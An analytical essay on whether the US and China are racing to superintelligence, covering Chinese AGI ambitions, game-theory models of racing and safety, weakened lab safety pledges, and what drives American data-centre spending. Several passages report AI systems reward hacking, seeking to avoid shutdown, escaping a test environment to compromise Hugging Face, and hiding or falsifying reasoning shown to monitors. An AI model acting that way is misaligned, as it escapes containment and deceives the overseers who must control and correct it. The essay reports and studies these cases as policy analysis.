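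Ó hÉigeartaigh says the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He does not deny that China competes. The evidence supports his claim much better than it supports the idea that China has no wish to lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

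Talk of a race could also start one, because Chinese leaders may feel that they have to race if they come to believe that America is racing for dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

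The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. The foundation works on global catastrophic risks, and a reader might expect its grantees to favour regulation. The article also criticises some of those grantees. The foundation funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two research groups that the article includes among those that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million.

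### Chinese developers who want AGI

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. AGI has been Zhipu's long-term goal since its founding, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chan treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions, but Qian finds that a growing number of founders and senior scientists say AGI is their goal. The Wire China argues that it was a mistake to think Chinese companies cared only about deployment, citing the strong models they released in 2026.

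Some Chinese companies now talk about AI that improves itself. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general approach "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu is at least one exception.

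These statements deserve the same suspicion as American ones. Zhipu's chief executive, for example, described his path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Transformer also doubts that funding matches these ambitions, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison is now dated, because Zhipu and its Chinese peers have raised far more in 2026, though still much less than OpenAI.

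Many of the Chinese researchers who want AGI do not expect to get there mainly by automating AI research, as Silicon Valley does. Qian describes a Chinese alternative that runs through the physical world:

1. A model learns from images, sound and video as well as text.
2. It uses what it has learnt to predict how the world will respond to an action.
3. A robot carries out the action.
4. The result goes back into the model as training data, and the cycle starts again.

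Supporters include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Not every Chinese laboratory agrees. DeepSeek shows little interest in robots, and Zhipu focuses on coding agents.

This theory makes it harder to separate deployment from a drive for AGI. A warehouse robot can help with a shrinking workforce and also collect data for a more general model. CSET reports that the developers of a city-wide AI project in Wuhan expect data from every part of human activity to help bring about AGI. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories have learnt to present AGI research as a contribution to AI+. Government support for robots therefore fits both Chan's reading and Johnson's.

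Qian suspects that chip shortages made this theory attractive, since China does have robots and factories. If so, Chinese companies might move closer to the American approach once they have enough chips.

The growth in spending also fits both readings. China's capital spending on AI infrastructure is on course to double in 2026. Companies racing to AGI would build data centres, but so would companies whose chatbots and agents were gaining customers. ByteDance, the biggest contributor to this year's growth, runs one of China's best-known chatbots. A breakdown of how much new capacity goes to training frontier models and how much to serving customers would help show which reading is right.

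Chinese researchers worry about falling behind. Zhipu's Tang Jie warned in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed". But he thought that adding computing power was bringing smaller returns, and he proposed judging companies by how much intelligence they gain from each unit of resources. He did not conclude that China should try to outspend America.

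### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, that is hard to reconcile with the comparison to electricity. Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also describes AI as unlike any existing technology because it develops so quickly and by itself.

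Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports. As recently as September, China had dismissed a week of American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), which described Beijing as more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart. But in January the *People's Daily* had already printed a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and an AI safety researcher (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*).

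The passage on human survival is a small part of the essay. Qing Yuan writes more about the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that put 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital in a few developed countries. Qing Yuan also condemns export controls and asks governments to keep AI under human control at all times while leaving industry room to experiment. The essay does not propose slowing AI development, but it does suggest starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief.

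Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Even on the stronger reading, the essay is weak evidence of whether China is trying to build AGI first, because a government that believed in an intelligence explosion might race to start one or want to prevent one. The essay does weaken the claim that Chinese officials think of AI only as an economic tool.

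### Signs of a state-led drive to AGI

Speeches and plans have not settled the dispute, so better evidence would be actions that Beijing would have little reason to take unless it was trying to reach AGI quickly. The clearest would be to centralise computing power. Many companies use China's scarce advanced chips for chatbots, shopping and advertising as well as research. Moving those chips to one or two laboratories would reduce the companies' revenue and slow the wider use of AI that the government has promised.

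The national computing network in China's new five-year plan does not by itself prove a drive toward AGI, because it could serve the AI+ initiative by renting capacity to thousands of firms. Reserving most of the network's best chips for a single training run would suggest that AGI was the goal.

| Possible sign | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The state gathers chips for one or two training projects | Transformer finds no concerted move to do this |
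| Beijing lets companies buy every foreign chip they can get | Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to favour Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings |
| A national plan gives AGI a deadline and a budget | The passage that Qian quotes from the five-year plan asks only for exploration |
| Leading developers stop publishing their models | Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released open-weight models in 2026, according to Zhou |
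| The state imposes secrecy and restricts researchers | *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* sees less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States |

China's limits on H200 imports are probably the best evidence against a short race. A government that expected AGI within a year or two would have little reason to turn down better chips while its own factories caught up. But the limits also fit a longer race, in which China wants to reach AGI without depending on American suppliers. The travel advice could be a precaution against losing staff or secrets, as in any valuable industry.

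Chinese companies could also get close to AGI without a state-led drive. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It also reported that the institute was feeding records of the system's work back into training. Qian points out that both efforts resemble the self-improvement American laboratories are trying to achieve, although neither organisation described its work that way. Companies automate coding to save time and money, whatever they think of AGI, so their use of AI in research may give earlier warning of progress towards it than any government plan.

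## The case that racing endangers the winner too

Some writers think that racing towards superintelligence would endanger the United States even if it won, whether or not Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Winning would remove only the first of the three dangers that Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung name in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: America could lose the race, provoke a war, or build a system that nobody can control.

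### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could goad China into a race and then lose it, though they discuss this risk least. At most one country can reach superintelligence first, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

Those who make this case see several ways a race could lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some governments might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have said they won't, but the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated the decision, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want a similar system. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so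 a race would raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which already worries both sides.

The third danger comes from how developers train AI. They reward a system for behaviour that only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system with almost any goal would also have a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was far from a permanent loss of control, but it happened even though OpenAI was trying to contain the models.

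A race would leave less time to solve such problems, draw researchers away from safety and encourage secrecy. It could also let the least cautious developer decide the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Surveys like this show that the worry is common among experts, but they don't establish that it is correct.

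### The Manhattan Trap

People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts both assumptions and argues that if an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing should see the project as a threat to its survival. China would then have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished, because afterwards it would be too late.

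They find only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk, and each has a problem:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then America would have no rival to race against.
- America might keep its progress secret. But the buildings, power supply and staff would be very hard to hide.
- China might hold its fire because it expected to win. But the race would then have to be so close that neither side could afford to stop for safety.

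Spying adds to the danger, because the United States loses its lead if Chinese agents can steal the research, and China has more reason to use force if they can't.

The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, since other countries could keep up with gradual progress or step in to stop it. But quick progress leaves little time to develop controls, and controls that work on one system may fail on a much more capable one. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be the worst possible system to lose control of, though they do not estimate the chance of losing control.

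Even a system that obeyed its owners could damage the country that built it. The company, project leader or security agency in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think a safe system would have to refuse some of its operators' orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Deciding which orders it should refuse takes time and public debate, which a secret race doesn't allow. This objection is awkward for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, because both want America to win to protect democracy.

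*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) uses the atomic bomb as an example of a race that endangered its winner. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than it had been before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the risk of war at between one in three and one in two. However, the history counts against part of the article's argument, since America did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during its monopoly.

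Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 9 points instead of 2, the government should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so. If it were worth more than 10, the government should race whatever its rival did. People who expect a controllable system and a lasting American victory are in effect assigning a high value to racing alone.

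Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational government might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. On these estimates, it should go ahead.

That example assumes America has already won the race, but a country that is still racing may lose. If America has an 80% chance of winning and a 90% chance of controlling what it builds, racing turns out well only 72% of the time, while stopping turns out well 80% of the time. Racing would be the better choice only if America's chance of winning was above 89%, and any added risk of war would raise that figure. But if China had a 50% chance of building superintelligence after America stopped, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to make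 racing the better choice.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how far competition would push AI developers to neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so added safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

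A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by *D*, which the paper writes as Δ. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

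1. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.
2. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff is then just below *s* − *D* as well.
3. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* − *D* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

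With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can win the race with a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the leader still wins, but its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

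| Teams and enmity | Risk if teams know no one's capability, even their own | Risk if teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Having more competitors also increases the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model with a similar result, in which dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

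These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, a lead of 0.2 equals the speed a team would gain by accepting 20 more percentage points of disaster risk, and nobody knows how to convert a three-month lead into that unit. The model also assumes that teams choose their safety level once, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that a one-off choice leaves out how rivals watch and respond to each other.

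The most important assumption is that safety work slows development. Some safety work makes models more useful, and a company can sell a reliable product for more. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect the conflict between safety and speed to grow. Computing power keeps making it cheaper to have AI do a task, while checking the result still takes human time. A company that skips the checks keeps the gain and leaves other people with much of the risk.

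Theorists disagree about whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make racers more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it would, because a rival's success would look less bad by comparison and *e* would fall. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that harm that falls equally on everyone cancels out of each racer's decision and so deters nobody. The difference probably depends on whether a racer thinks its own haste adds to the danger or expects the same danger whoever wins.

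Under the formula *D*/*e*, halving enmity also makes the leader as safe as doubling its lead would. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that a promise to share the prize can have this effect. If the winner gave half of it to causes that both teams valued as much as their own success, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the 80% risk in the earlier example would fall to 60%. Amodei's entente includes an offer to share the benefits of AI, which should reduce enmity, but it also aims for military superiority over China, which should increase it.

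### What competition has done to safety commitments

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer loosening a commitment and citing its rivals. Semafor reported that under its earlier policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it was sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also said that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, according to Firstpost.

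OpenAI gave itself room to do something similar in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause allows a weaker standard under certain conditions, whereas Anthropic removed a promise.

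Both companies reason much like the teams in the model, though a company could also cite rivals to excuse a change it wants for other reasons. Neither statement mentions China, and both companies' closest competitors are American, so the two cases are better evidence about competition between companies than between countries. The rivalry with China adds to the pressure through government policy, since the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground as a reason not to regulate AI.

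AI companies and the US government have sometimes put caution ahead of competition. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking skills, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In August OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. Competition for talented staff can therefore favour caution.

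The caution had limits. Two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. It planned to restrict the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Withholding a model from customers also deals with only part of the danger, because an AI system could escape control inside a company. Anthropic had no plans to release a system it called Model 2, but its staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

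In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

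These sources are anonymous, and their number does not show what share of the staff agrees with them. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, which again points to commercial pressure more than to China. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

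### Replies from supporters of racing

Supporters of racing answer that a large lead would give America time to be careful, and the formula *D*/*e* supports this up to a point. But the formula assumes that the leader wants as much safety as its lead allows. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration does, because they think it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The government's June request to OpenAI is some evidence against them, though it concerned the release of one model. They also ask how Aschenbrenner's plan would lead to a safety agreement. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing America more harm than it could bear.

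The political scientist James Fearon questions whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report his view that countries could protect their submarines, missile launchers and other nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China has much less reason to strike first, and America has much less reason to race, because the winner could not impose its will on a nuclear power. The risk of losing control of AI would remain. War might also still break out, since a government that wrongly feared for its deterrent could be quick to fire in a crisis.

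A preventive attack seems unlikely at present. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge three reasons: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not stop the other side's programme, and few leaders would seem likely to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. Katzke and Futerman add that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike might look less risky than a full war. They cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to force. But players in such a game know that superintelligence is coming, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what governments that do not yet believe it would do. This disbelief makes an attack less likely but also weakens the pressure for safety,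 and the *Qiushi* essay suggests that the disbelief may be fading in China.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Whether racing is the better choice for America depends largely on how likely it is to control what it builds, how likely it is to win, and how likely China is to go ahead if America stops. Outside researchers could better estimate the chance of control by testing whether each generation of the strongest internal models can evade its controls, and publishing the results. Racing becomes easier to defend if the controls catch a growing share of evasion attempts as models improve. If that share falls, a longer lead would help only if the leader used it to stop.

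Companies' records could show whether being ahead makes them more cautious. The model predicts that a developer will spend more time and computing power on safety when its nearest rival is far behind. Anthropic withheld Mythos while OpenAI was still finishing a similar AI system, which fits the prediction, but OpenAI, which was behind, planned to restrict its system too. A fair test would compare many releases by the same companies, some made with wide leads and some with narrow ones.

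The chance that China would go ahead alone is harder to estimate while America keeps building. Signs of a state-led drive to AGI, such as gathering China's best chips for one project, would raise the estimate. Naval exercises would provide the most useful evidence about the risk of war. If they showed that AI let one side reliably track the other's missile submarines, Fearon's reply would be much weaker and a preventive attack more plausible, though both governments would probably keep such results secret.

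## Whether fear of China drives American spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for most of the data centres that American companies are building, and they have reasons to spend other than fear of China. They may be more afraid of each other, and of OpenAI and Anthropic, than of any Chinese company. They may also expect customers to buy the computing power. Supporters and critics of racing nevertheless often write as if fear of China explained the construction.

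All of these explanations could be partly right, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | When spending should rise | Who should spend most | What executives should tell shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of China | After Chinese advances | Companies that compete with Chinese ones or sell to the armed forces | China's progress makes investment urgent |
| Fear of American rivals | After a rival releases a better model or announces a bigger budget | Companies building frontier models, even if they sell little computing power | Falling behind would cost more than building too much |
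| Expected demand | As orders and revenue grow | Companies with the most orders | Customers want more than the company can supply |

### The DeepSeek shock

The best single test of whether fear of China drives American spending came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 performed about as well as leading American models, using a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed those models needed. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was repeating talk of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed America in 1957.

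On 27 January, however, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. If they had expected fear of China to drive American spending, they would have had a reason to buy Nvidia's shares.

The big companies kept spending. Before R1 came out, Microsoft had announced that it would spend $80 billion in its financial year, and it kept to that plan. Meta announced $60 to $65 billion for 2025 on the last trading day before Nvidia's fall and raised the range to $64 to $72 billion in April. Amazon forecast about $100 billion in February, and by July it was spending at a faster rate than that. Alphabet forecast $75 billion in February and $85 billion in July.

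American companies' spending was already growing just as fast before R1, so these increases don't show that China's progress frightened them into spending more. The four companies' combined capex was about $150 billion in 2023. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, and the total for 2025 was about $410 billion. Spending therefore rose by roughly 65% in both the year before R1 and the year after it. Construction also takes too long for R1 to explain much of the 2025 total. Amazon starts paying for a data centre two years before it can install servers there, so it had begun work on the buildings that opened in 2025 well before R1.

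The companies mostly gave other reasons. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it. Meta attributed its April increase to additional data centres for AI and more expensive hardware. According to an article on TechYes, Alphabet said its July increase was "primarily to meet cloud customer demand". The article suggested that Alphabet might also want to keep pace with OpenAI and Meta.

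Two days after Nvidia's fall, Mark Zuckerberg brought up China, telling Meta's shareholders that the world would settle on one open-source standard for AI and that America would benefit if the standard were American. That was a reason to give models away, but only indirectly to build more data centres. By October he was defending still higher spending without that argument. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025), and Meta's shares plunged.

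Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a second, weaker test. That month, Amazon raised its spending forecast for the year by $20 billion and Google raised its by $15 billion. But Google attributed its increase mainly to faster delivery of equipment, and Amazon's was partly due to higher component prices. From July to October, the four companies' combined forecast fell slightly. They were already short of equipment, so they could not have built much faster even if K3 had alarmed them.

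R1 had a clearer effect on politics. Liu and Widder found that American officials responded by calling for energy dominance and faster construction.

### What executives tell shareholders and officials

In July 2026 all four companies explained their spending to shareholders. Nobody mentioned China on the calls held by Alphabet (AllMind's transcript), Amazon (VectorShift's transcript), Microsoft (2026) or Meta (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026).

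| Company | Mentions of China | Reason for spending | Signed orders not yet delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0 | "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital" | $496 billion in its cloud business, about 2.5 times the level a year earlier |
| Alphabet | 0 | Customer demand, and keeping its models at the frontier | $514 billion in its cloud business, up from $108 billion |
| Microsoft | 0 | "Demand signals across our portfolio" | $678 billion from business customers, up 84% |
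| Meta | 0 | Demand for its own products, and being "a leading lab" | No figure given |

The year-earlier figure for Alphabet comes from Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings*. Orders of this size support the demand explanation, as do the companies' purchasing habits. Amazon buys most servers only a few months before it needs them. It says the servers pay for themselves in just under three years and most customers sign for at least five years. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told an analyst that if demand changed, the company would slow its purchases of processors, which make up the largest part of its costs. Amazon's chief executive said its planned capex was still not enough to meet demand (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*).

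But some of this demand comes from the race between American AI developers. Microsoft's orders grew by 84%, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI. Those rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, or almost a third, of Microsoft's outstanding orders. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to several gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. These developers order computing power partly because they fear falling behind each other, and they pay for much of it with investors' money. However, almost 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue last year came from customers that do not build frontier models, and those customers accounted for all the growth in its orders in the latest quarter.

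Fear of American rivals also affects how the companies use their computing power. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that when the company allocates its chips, its first priority is to stay competitive in developing AGI. How many chips this takes depends on how far the best models have advanced. Zuckerberg said that a substantial amount of Meta's computing power goes to training models.

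Meta is the best company for distinguishing spending driven by fear of rivals from spending driven by demand, because it is one of the four largest spenders but has no large cloud business. Its finance chief, Susan Li, expects its existing users and advertisers to need the capacity whether or not its models are among the best. Zuckerberg added that other companies had offered to rent Meta's computing power for much more than Meta paid for it. So even Meta's spending could make commercial sense without a race. But Meta also pays to build its own models, which it would have less reason to do if it were content to use another company's.

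An analyst asked Zuckerberg whether Meta could rely on open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, instead of building its own. Still without naming China, he replied that open-weight models were weaker than frontier models, and that policy debates and other companies' decisions made it risky to depend on them.

The companies' annual reports mention China mainly as a source of sales, supplies and legal risk. Meta's report for 2024, for example, attributes about $18 billion of revenue to customers in China, mostly companies advertising to people outside China.

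Executives talk about China far more when they address officials and the public than on earnings calls. Within weeks of the July call, Zuckerberg published his essay on keeping America's lead over China. In a January 2025 post, Microsoft announced its $80 billion plan and warned of subsidised Chinese AI in developing countries. That May its president, Brad Smith, testified at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". OpenAI, which holds no public earnings calls, brought up China throughout its submission on the AI Action Plan.

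That contrast is only illustrative, because it rests on four calls and a handful of statements. Researchers have studied some of the relevant texts more systematically, but not to find out whether fear of China drives American spending. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* searches earnings calls for sentences about AI, measures how optimistic they are and examines whether optimism leads to investment, but it does not measure fear of China. Liu and Widder compared official statements and online discussions of DeepSeek in both countries, but not what companies told their shareholders.

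Silence on earnings calls is weak evidence that executives do not fear China. Shareholders want to hear about returns, and they have punished spending that seems to bring too little. Chittum reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October when it missed profit and revenue forecasts, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. An executive who privately worried about China would still have good reason to talk about customers. The signed orders are better evidence than what executives say, because they commit customers to pay.

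Chinese companies spend far less than American ones even though they are behind in chips and computing power, which suggests that fear of a foreign rival is not enough to drive spending. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* discusses a Chinese article that blames poor returns on investment on low use of AI, and dismisses export controls as an excuse for not spending. The article seems to go too far, since Rhodium found that chip shortages have held spending down. But weak demand probably explains part of the gap, as we would expect if companies invest mainly to serve customers.

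### Startup investors and the claim about China

Some venture investors have more to gain from talk of a Chinese threat than Amazon or Google do, because they own companies that sell to the armed forces. Andreessen Horowitz, which invoked China in opposing California's SB 1047, runs an investment practice called American Dynamism. It backs companies in defence, aerospace, manufacturing and other industries the firm considers important to the national interest, according to the AI Now Institute. Jacob Helberg of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum. Investors and lawmakers have met there since 2023 to counter Chinese influence on American technology. President Trump later nominated Helberg to a senior economic post.

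Such investors profit if the argument helps their companies get contracts, looser rules or a higher share price, and Aschenbrenner may profit too through his investment fund. But this does not show that the argument brings in much money. Andreessen Horowitz allocated about 8% of the money it raised to American Dynamism both before and after the DeepSeek shock: $600 million of $7.2 billion in April 2024, and about $1.2 billion of $15 billion in January 2026.

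Most of the recent growth in venture funding has gone to a few AI developers that sell mainly to businesses and consumers. CSIS also finds that American investment depends heavily on expected productivity gains. Some investors may still hope that the government would rescue companies it considers vital to competition with China. That hope could make them willing to pay more for shares, even if they never mention China as a reason.

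### Fear that removes obstacles

Fear of China can increase spending even if companies invest for other reasons. A company that wants to build a data centre for its customers needs land, electricity and permits, and it can get them faster if officials believe that delay would help China. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, it also ordered faster federal permits for data centres. Officials under President Biden were already worried about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios column whose writers recall that Biden's senior advisers brought every private conversation about AI back to China.

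The same fear has helped companies avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute reports that opponents used the arms-race argument against a federal privacy law, a set of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In its account, the argument was first used to oppose rules and is now used to support subsidies and direct investment. The account does not show how many of these bills would have passed without the argument. Rhodium Group finds that overconfidence also influenced policy, because Washington believed it could "lock in" an American lead with chips, cloud computing and research.

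Removing obstacles to construction, such as a lack of power or permits, matters most when demand exceeds supply, as all four companies said it did in July. Companies with customers waiting would soon use extra power for new data centres, but in a slump it would make little difference. Fear of China is therefore a plausible cause of how fast American companies build, although demand from customers and competition with American rivals better explain why they want to build.

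### The missile gap and the Fifth Generation

Fear of a foreign rival has clearly driven American government spending in the past. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the Gaither committee, an official panel, proposed about $44 billion of additional defence spending over five years. The following year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, with satellite photographs available, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. It probably had four, and the United States had far more.

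President Eisenhower had resisted most of the panel's proposals. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" and, once in office, added about $6 billion to the defence budget by July 1961. More than half of that was for a crisis over Berlin, so the supposed gap cannot explain the whole increase. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no gap, but the government still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the armed forces, contractors and members of Congress had their own reasons to want them.

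The missiles also helped create the modern chip industry. In 1962 the government bought every integrated circuit that American companies made, at an average price of about $50. The largest early customers were the Minuteman II missile and Apollo moon programmes. By 1968 the average price was a little over $2, and private customers were buying most of the output.

The second scare was about AI itself. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded with its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, compared with roughly $400 million for the Japanese project. Japan's engineers built working machines that processed many logical steps at once, but cheaper general-purpose computers improved so quickly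 that few customers wanted them. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software to anyone who wanted it.

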